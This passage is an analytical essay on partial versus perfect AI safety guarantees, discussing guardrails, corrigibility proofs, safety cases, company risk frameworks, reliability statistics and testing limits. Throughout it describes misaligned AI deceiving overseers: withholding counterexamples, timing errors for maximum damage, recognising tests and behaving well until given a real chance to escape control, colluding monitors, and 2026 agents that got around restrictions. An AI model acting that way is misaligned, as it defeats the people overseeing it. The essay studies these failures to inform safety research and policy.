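Faster proofs don't correct a bad specification. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI can easily prove that it does. The person forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

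Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann's plan for ARIA also expects AI to take over the proving. As this happens, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. But ARIA is betting that AI can help with specifications sooner than Dickson predicted, through tools that let it suggest specifications and look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Such a tool might well have flagged the case where a motor is slowing down. But a misaligned AI could withhold the very counterexample it intends to use, so somebody else has to look for it too.

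## Guarantees limited by probability, time or stakes

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that cover everything a system might do. Other researchers seek weaker guarantees. They limit the probability that an action does harm, check only a certain number of steps, or rely on good average behaviour where no single mistake matters much. Each approach could provide sufficient control if its limit is strict enough and its assumptions are true.

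### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability that each of an AI's actions will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit. The true theory of the world is unknown, so the program has to base its estimates on many possible theories.

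Imagine an AI that manages an electricity grid and is about to switch off a power line. The data so far leave three theories open:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The line is a spare | 90% | 0.1% |
| The line carries some of the load | 9% | 1% |
| The line supplies a hospital | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.78%. A guardrail that used this average with a limit of 2% would allow the action, even though the true risk may be 60%. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that person. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safer, but a large committee will usually include somebody who predicts disaster whatever the action is.

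The guardrail therefore considers only plausible theories:

1. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data. Bayes' theorem updates this as data arrive.
2. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable.
3. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
4. It blocks the action if any remaining theory puts the chance of harm above the limit.

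If α is 0.05, the hospital theory is excluded because 1% is less than 5% of the total, so the AI may switch off the line. If α is 0.004, the theory is included and the guardrail blocks the action.

Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem shows that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail never drops that theory, however long it runs. This is because the true theory describes the process that produces the data. Unlucky data can lower its probability, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the true chance. If the hospital theory is true and its prior was 10%, setting α to 0.004 gives a guarantee that holds with at least 95% probability.

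The allowance δ covers the guardrail's whole life, but the limit on harm applies to each action, so the risk accumulates. If δ is 1% and the limit is one in a million per action, the total risk over 10,000 actions is at most 2%.

The method also partly answers Arvan's worry about rules that fit all the evidence equally well. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts only what people record as harm. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so data from before the tampering can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and follows the more cautious one. If that theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But the same rule also keeps theories that wrongly predict disaster from harmless actions, if no data can contradict them.

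### What the experiment and the assumptions show

To test the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms. In each of 10,000 games, an AI could pull an arm up to 25 times. The payouts followed one of 1,024 equally likely patterns, which the AI had to infer from experience. A very high payout made the machine explode and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety.

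The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, because that is the prior of the true pattern. A 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore applies only towards the cautious end of the range, where the guardrail may be too restrictive to be useful.

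The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers. If none of the theories includes the hospital, they might all give the action a low risk. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on this theorem, argues that checking this condition means verifying that the AI's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. Designers could include a vast range of theories to make the true one more likely to be among them. But the priors have to add up to 1, so the true theory's prior would probably be tiny. That would require a tiny α, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

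Bengio and colleagues point out that if the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the guardrail will at least settle on the theories closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts ordinary data could still be wrong about a rare disaster. They also leave open how to calculate the probabilities efficiently, how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something measurable, and how to stop an AI from finding loopholes in the estimates.

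The guardrail is part of Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the plan relies on a fixed training objective that doesn't reward the AI for its effects on the world. But Bengio and his co-authors concede that others could easily add software that turns the finished system into an agent. Companies and governments would have to prevent this, because no theorem about the training can.

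### Checking a limited number of steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a guarantee limited in time instead. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi proposes giving an AI five goals in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The goals' weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that an AI that pursues these goals exactly is corrigible.

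But an attacker might rewrite the AI's goals. Nayebi shows that no procedure can determine, for every modified AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. The proof uses a program much like HaltHarm, which misbehaves only if some other computation stops.

Checking an AI's safety is much easier over a fixed number of steps, called a finite horizon. The inspector runs many simulations of that length and counts how often the AI breaks a rule. Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island" and concludes that an inspector can efficiently decide whether the AI is safe within them.

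That conclusion is too strong, because Nayebi defines an AI as safe if its probability of breaking a rule within the horizon is exactly zero, but the proposed test passes any AI with an estimated probability below 25%. An AI with a 10% chance of disabling its off switch would usually pass.

Running more simulations can put a stricter limit on the chance of misbehavior, but can't efficiently show that the chance is zero. Suppose an AI randomly guesses the answer to a logic puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices and disables its off switch if the guess is right. The chance that it disables the switch is about one in a trillion if the puzzle has one solution, and zero if it has none. A fast test for whether the chance is exactly zero would therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this for all large puzzles.

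Simulation can still support sufficient control. If three million independent runs produce no violation, an inspector can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation per run is below one in a million.

This says nothing about what happens after the horizon, when an AI could still misbehave like Pérez-Acle's countdown program.

A short check can sometimes prevent later harm if it tests for the right thing. Disabling the off switch breaks Nayebi's rules immediately, even if the disaster comes years later. But an AI could prepare for a later disaster with steps that look innocent, such as leaving a message for another copy of itself.

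Inspectors could repeat the check before every block of steps. Nayebi considers horizons of thousands of tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces. An AI that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4,000 in 80 seconds. Approving a block of that length with three million simulated runs would take more than seven years at the same speed if the runs were done one after another, though computers could do them in parallel. A day contains 1,080 such blocks, so a risk of one in a million per block would come to about 0.1% a day.

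Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the probability of failure for an AI that has the five goals but learned them imperfectly. The bound is proportional to the size of the learning errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds of interaction. The theorem assumes that the AI gives each round much less weight than the one before, so late mistakes barely lower its overall score and a nearly perfect score doesn't rule them out. If each round counts for a third as much as the one before, the bound for ten rounds is nearly 30,000 times the bound for one.

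Another of Nayebi's results puts an upper limit on the probability that humans gradually lose control, provided the AI makes none of these mistakes. For 100 rounds, that limit is above 99%. The true probability could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

### Settings where one mistake doesn't matter

In his post *low stakes alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

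If a system in such a setting starts to behave badly, developers can retrain it before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. So they need only a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, not a guarantee that the system will handle every new situation correctly the first time.

A 2025 paper by Marie Buhl and three colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, builds on a similar idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the AI through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers to help a human judge. This is meant to make lying a losing strategy.

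Their argument has four parts:

- The AI has become good at the debate game.
- An AI that is good at the game gives mostly honest answers.
- Continued training keeps it honest while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The claim about honesty depends on training that explores enough possible behaviour. Otherwise, the AI might avoid good strategies that its developers want it to learn. The paper presents the whole argument as a sketch and identifies research problems that need solving before the argument is convincing.

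The tolerance for errors is essential. Suppose the research AI makes 10,000 decisions, and each has the same independent chance of being wrong:

| Error rate per decision | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |

An AI that does 10,000 tasks with an error rate of 1% will make about 100 errors. If each error wastes $1,000 of research, the total cost is about $100,000, which may be a small part of what the AI's work is worth. If any one error would kill everybody, the same AI is almost certain to do so. Continued training doesn't help in that case, because nobody would be left to retrain the system after the first failure.

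A misaligned AI could also choose when to be wrong. If it can get away with 100 errors, it can save them for the 100 decisions where they do the most damage. The setting therefore has to tolerate any 100 errors, not just 100 typical ones.

Developers can lower the stakes to some extent by ensuring that a false result does harm only if several independent checks all miss it. With three checks that each miss 1% of false results, one false result in a million gets through. Developers can also repeat important experiments before relying on the results. But some research is hard to make low-stakes. If the AI designs the safety training for a much more powerful successor, one well-hidden flaw could matter more than all the AI's other errors combined.

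### The cost of agreeing on many values

A proof that even approximate safety is impossible would be more worrying than a proof against perfect guarantees. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, comes closer to this than the halting-problem proofs do, because it allows for errors. In Nayebi's model, *N* people and AI systems exchange messages until their estimates for each of *M* objectives differ by at most ε, with a small permitted chance of failure. For some objectives and starting beliefs, the number of bits they need to exchange is at least proportional to

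*M* × *N*<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε)

This holds even if every participant is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. But the amount of communication need not be large. With 1,000 objectives, ten participants and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 660,000, so if the unknown constant is around 1, the messages would total less than 100 kilobytes. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million only triples that total.

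The work required becomes impossible if the number of objectives is enormous. If every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts about the world needed its own objective, there would be about 10<sup>15</sup> objectives. Nayebi concludes that nobody should try to encode all human values, and that a small set is more practical. The five goals for corrigibility are one such set.

Rare dangers are a separate problem for participants with limited computing power who learn from random samples. Nayebi constructs cases where the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of possible states, because the important difference lies in a state they almost never see. Nayebi infers from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that AI systems will exploit flaws in their objectives somewhere. The construction shows that hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that every useful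 objective is one of them. Developers can also search for known dangers deliberately, as Nayebi recommends, instead of relying on random samples to reveal them.

For two participants with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates an upper bound of about 10 to the power of 10<sup>13</sup> operations for one particular method, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This makes the guarantee for that method useless in practice, but another method might need far fewer operations.

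Agreement is also different from control, since an AI could agree perfectly with people about what they value and still pursue something else, and people could safely use an AI that disagrees with them about art. Nayebi's results rule out approximate agreement on too many things at once and make uniform safety across a huge range of situations look unrealistic. They don't rule out keeping the probability of catastrophe low for a system with a few well-chosen constraints, and Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle".

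### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that sufficient control comes closer to requiring perfection as AI becomes more capable. More capable AI can do more damage, so society will tolerate a smaller chance of failure. As capability grows without limit, the acceptable error rate approaches zero, while the work needed for verification grows exponentially. Even if this is right, the acceptable rate for any particular system is still above zero. Whether anyone can verify that a system meets that rate depends on how low the rate is and how much work verification takes.

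Yao's main theorem about verification concerns an AI that reads *m* yes-or-no inputs. Deciding whether the AI is safe on all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations of inputs is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Yao says the result also holds for error rates above zero, but the proof covers only rates below 1 in 2<sup>*m*</sup>, which even one unsafe combination would exceed.

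For a standard of one error in a billion, the proof therefore applies only if the AI has at most 29 inputs. An ordinary computer could check all of the roughly 537 million combinations of 29 inputs. For an AI with 100 inputs, the proof applies only to error rates below one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Yao writes that one in a billion falls "squarely within this intractable region" for complex systems, but the region moves further below one in a billion as systems become more complex. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites the result more cautiously, as applying to some settings with a "stringent safety requirement".

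Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the average error rate is below one in a billion. But Yao explicitly assumes that safety must hold on every input because Yao, like Hunt, expects highly capable AI systems to search for the cases where safeguards fail, a prediction the theorem doesn't prove.

Yao also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible ones, which would mean that a randomly chosen system has zero probability of being safe. The paper's own experiment contradicts this for simple systems, since 186 of the 50,000 random ones it tested (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%. The proof doesn't account for systems whose probability of harm is below the limit by some margin, which remain safe after any small enough change.

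A further theorem is supposed to extend impossibility results from zero error to small errors, but its proof depends on the false assumption that if the set of systems with no errors has measure zero, so does the set with few errors. The first set is a subset of the second, so it can have measure zero when the second does not. Similarly, the chance that somebody is exactly 170 centimetres tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, but plenty of people are within a centimetre of that height.

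Yao's calculation about speed is a better argument against careless claims of sufficient control. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion will make an error every 11.6 days on average. If any error could be catastrophic, keeping the risk below 1% a year would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 trillion per decision. Developers could hardly demonstrate such a low rate by testing decisions one at a time. They would have to make most decisions incapable of causing a catastrophe, or add safeguards that catch errors.

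## What companies and laws require, and what testing can show

An error rate of one in a billion at least gives a developer a definite standard. The companies building the most advanced AI have not committed to any such rate. They don't promise perfect guarantees either, so the proofs against perfect guarantees don't show that the companies' standards are impossible to meet.

### Acceptable risk without a number

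The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development.

How strict this requirement is depends on what "sufficiently" means. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

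In May 2026, OpenAI called this policy the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026) and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws. The framework defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. A perfect guarantee would also have to cover risks that are immaterial or that nobody foresaw.

Google DeepMind uses similar language. When it updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it said that before launching a model with certain dangerous capabilities, it would analyse how it had reduced the risks to "manageable levels".

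The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and allow a "safety margin" for errors in their assessments. A company may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But each company writes its own criteria, usually in terms of what a model can do, and the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

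OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU all ask for something like sufficient control, but none of them specifies how low the probability of catastrophe must be. Their documents therefore leave unclear whether a 1 in 1,000 risk would be acceptable.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising acceptable risk

Anthropic used to make the same kind of promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate measures in place.

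Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect that July separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving technology" that may become able to detect and manipulate tests.

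Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic has therefore dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals do, and now promises to publish a report every three to six months that estimates the risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

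Suppose other developers create a 10% risk of catastrophe. A careful company expects that joining them would add 1 percentage point, but that its safety research and influence on policy would take 2 points off their risk. If it is right, joining lowers the total to 9%. A comparison of risks and benefits then favours going ahead, even though a 9% risk of catastrophe exceeds every absolute limit anyone has proposed. The calculation also depends on the company's own estimate of how much it would reduce the others' risk, which it has an incentive to exaggerate.

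Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. The policy also keeps a stricter rule for cases where restraint would clearly help. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

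The claim that nobody proposes to meet a perfect standard is therefore right about these companies and the EU, but not quite right about Tegmark and Omohundro. Critics of the companies don't need to demand perfection, though, because they can point out that Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to reach even an acceptable level of risk on its own.

### What "low" means in a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words. It argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

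The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the pieces fit together. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is

probability that it exists × harm it would do × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is then 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.1% and 80%, which gives 0.02%. The second figure is 20 times lower, and both readings are reasonable. (Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because even uncontained misalignment might do less harm than that.)

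Verbal ratings are more useful for comparing one report with the next, because a reader can see the direction of a change without knowing the numbers. In an earlier assessment of possible sabotage by its models, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

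Outside reviewers have found it hard to check such ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was "very low". It concluded that the argument didn't adequately support the rating, but not that the risk was high. METR's later review of the misalignment argument was lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied only on the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

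In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one dangerous level of capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

### What would permit superintelligence

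People who want to stop the development of superintelligence ask for more. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it.

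Neither condition requires a proof. Scientists broadly agree that flying is safe, even though aircraft occasionally crash, so they could also reach a consensus that a system with a very low risk is safe. They could also fail to reach one about a system that was in fact safe. Because the other condition is public support, even a flawless safety argument would not be enough. This fits the view that nobody should impose a risk of extinction on people without their consent.

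Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Such a ban would apply to a system because of what it can do, however small its developer thinks the risk is. Unless the law exempted systems that pass a safety test, the developer of a safe superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to change it.

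### Would a demand for proof be a permanent ban?

Legislators might instead allow superintelligence only after somebody proves it safe. If no such proof is possible, the law is in effect a permanent ban, though legislators who expected a proof within ten years would not have known that when they voted for it.

This reasoning is valid, but whether its premise is true depends on what the law means by a proof. A law could require the regulator to have a procedure that correctly judges every possible AI, and the halting-problem proof shows that no such procedure can exist. But a regulator doesn't need one, because it can refuse any system submitted without a proof.

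A law could also require a proof that the system meets an approved specification within an approved model of the world. Some simple systems, such as the program that controls two motors, could pass. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could never pass, but there is no specification that rules out every way of causing a catastrophe. The law would therefore ban superintelligence for an unknown length of time.

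If the law required certainty that the real system would never cause a catastrophe, the ban would be permanent even without the undecidability theorems, because any safety argument might be flawed.

Someone who accepts the no-partial-safety premise may think a permanent ban is right. They should then argue for it as a ban, because no progress in verification would ever satisfy the law. Others may want to allow systems with a very small probability of catastrophe. But that could also amount to a ban if nobody could gather evidence that a system met the limit, and aviation shows how soon a limit becomes too small to verify.

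### Three billion hours without a failure

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from the accident record. Regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, to failures of the aircraft's systems. Then they assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft and divided that rate equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each.

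Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, we need a test so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one in a billion, this comes to three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

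| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Testing needed without any failure | Time with 10,000 copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million hours | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion hours | 34 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level.

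Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. They considered someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. That person should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. Someone could be more confident only if they had strong reasons before the test began, and most of their confidence would then come from those reasons.

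The problem is worse for extinction. Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year applies to the whole world, so ruling out a higher risk by observation alone would take 300 million years of AI use without a catastrophe. Running more copies of a system can't shorten this, because we have only one world to observe. If the copies interact, or all respond to the same event, they also aren't independent trials.

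### How regulators certify aircraft anyway

Regulators approve new aircraft without waiting 340,000 years because they rely on much more than test flights. For each failure that could destroy the aircraft, engineers draw a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. They know from experience how often a pump or a sensor breaks, and use these rates to calculate the probability of each combination.

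Backup systems seem to make very low failure rates easier to verify. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and needs only one, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can check the rate for each computer in about 3,000 hours, so 9,000 hours of testing seem to be enough, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take three billion.

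Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so engineers don't assign it a failure rate in this way. Regulators require a demanding process for writing and checking it. For the most critical software, developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement and test every condition in every decision. For example, if the software acts only when the wheels are down and the speed is low, the tests must show that changing either condition can change the result. The process finds many mistakes, but nobody can derive a failure probability of one in a billion from it. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that good practice alone could justify such a figure.

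Engineers also change designs gradually and learn from accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after a control system that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The regulators' certification process had failed, but they could then ground the aircraft and require changes, which no one could do after human extinction.

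### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. They had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Then they ran all the versions on a million test cases.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers got them wrong without copying one another.

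When safeguards are all more likely to fail in the same situations, multiplying their average failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that each of three safeguards fails in 10% of hard situations and never in easy ones. Each safeguard's average failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the three averages gives one in a billion. But all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the hard situations, which is 1 in 100,000 of all situations. The true rate is 10,000 times the calculated one. An adversary who chose only hard situations would get past all three safeguards once in every 1,000 attempts.

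AI developers usually train a model to behave well, test it, limit what it can do, and monitor it while it works. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to use AI to analyse records of its AI development for security threats and for bad behaviour by people or AI systems. An AI monitor can read far more than any human team, but it may share the blind spots of the model it is checking if the two are similar, and a misaligned monitor might even help that model.

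The same difficulty affects Anthropic's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Thezvi disagrees, because such misalignment would by definition have escaped detection already. Suppose the safeguards would stop 90% of all misaligned models. Those that have passed every test are likely to be the best at hiding, so the safeguards may stop far fewer than 90% of them. The last factor in the formula for expected harm has to be estimated for the models that passed the tests.

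### Estimating rare failures in AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying risk assessment methods from aerospace and nuclear power to AI. An assessor traces the steps by which a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society, estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is, and records the evidence and assumptions.

The old methods need changing for AI because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid into generators, cables and transformers. An AI may also find a way to fail that nobody has diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore recommend estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for AI that lacks technical guarantees.

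Combining wide probability bands produces even wider ones. If a catastrophe takes three steps, and each has a probability between 1% and 10% once the previous one has happened, the total probability is between one in a million and one in 1,000. That range can still settle a decision. If it describes the risk for one year, even its lower end is 100 times Russell's limit, so a regulator using that limit would refuse permission. Bands are much less useful for showing that a risk is low enough, because every step needs evidence and the assessor may have missed a route to catastrophe.

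Researchers have also found ways to estimate how likely some rare behaviours are without waiting to see them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), studied small models on precisely defined distributions of inputs. One of its methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare output, samples them more often, and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

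Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only to one kind of request, which makes up one in a million of all requests. A tester tries 10,000 requests of that kind and gets ten dangerous answers, a rate of 1 in 1,000. The rate over all requests is then about one in a billion. Random testing would take about a billion requests to produce a single dangerous answer. Focusing tests on the risky kind of request is called importance sampling, and it works only if the tester can find that kind. Wu and Hilton found that it did better than both random sampling and a method that extrapolates from a model's internal numbers.

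Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate in another way. They estimate the probability that the model will respond to each test query with a certain bad behaviour, then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add queries. If the highest is 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, 1 in 10,000 among 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 among 100,000, it would reach 1 in 10 among ten million on the same trend. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing power-seeking actions.

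This is useful to a company that tests a model on thousands of queries and then releases it to millions of people. Like any extrapolation, it is reliable only if the trend continues and later queries resemble the earlier ones. An AI that was honest until it became powerful would show no trend, because none of the test queries would give it power. These estimates are therefore better evidence about average-case safety than about a strategic adversary.

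### Tests that are safe or conclusive

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024) that tests can't solve this problem for the most capable AI. The paper concerns AI that plans over long periods and learns to maximise a reward. If it were capable enough, such an AI could have reason to take control from people so that nobody could withhold its reward.

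Testing whether the agent would do this could itself end in disaster if the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until it has a real one, so passing the test would not be conclusive. Cohen and colleagues recommend that governments prohibit the development of sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

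This recommendation doesn't depend on the premise that safety can't be partial. A regulator who would accept a small risk can still refuse a system if no safe test could show that its risk is small.

But inconclusive tests can provide evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is misaligned, and that a misaligned agent recognises 90% of tests, behaves well in those and fails the rest, while an aligned agent passes every test. After one pass, the chance of misalignment falls only to 9.1%. If the tests are independent, 20 passes bring it down to about 1.3%.

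But the tests may share a feature, such as an unrealistic style, that lets an agent recognise them all. If an agent that recognises one test recognises all 20, 20 passes are no more informative than one, and the chance stays at 9.1%. If it recognises every possible test, the chance remains 10%. Multiplying the results of similar tests is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of similar safeguards.

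The dilemma matters less if testers can create fake opportunities that an agent can't tell from real ones, or can read its intentions from its internal workings. One limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If an agent is too weak to escape, testers can safely offer it a real opportunity and watch what it does. They learn only how that agent behaves, and have to argue separately that a stronger one would do the same.

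### Surviving the failures of 2026

Accidental failures of safeguards in the real world also serve as tests. In 2026 AI companies and a government institute disclosed several cases in which AI agents got around restrictions or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None led to a catastrophe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes its own cases to poor operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Axios, Anthropic also raised its risk rating because of such incidents.

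These failures show that people can lose control of an AI system for a while and recover, so any argument that every lapse leads straight to disaster is wrong about current systems. The failures also gave developers real examples to study, which is what people hope "warning shots" will provide.

It is much weaker evidence that the next failure will be harmless. If each incident had a 26% chance of ending in catastrophe, we would still have a 5% chance of surviving ten of them, so ten harmless incidents can't by themselves rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. A better reason to think the risk was lower is that the agents involved probably lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. But that reason gets weaker as AI systems become more capable, even if the number of harmless incidents keeps growing.
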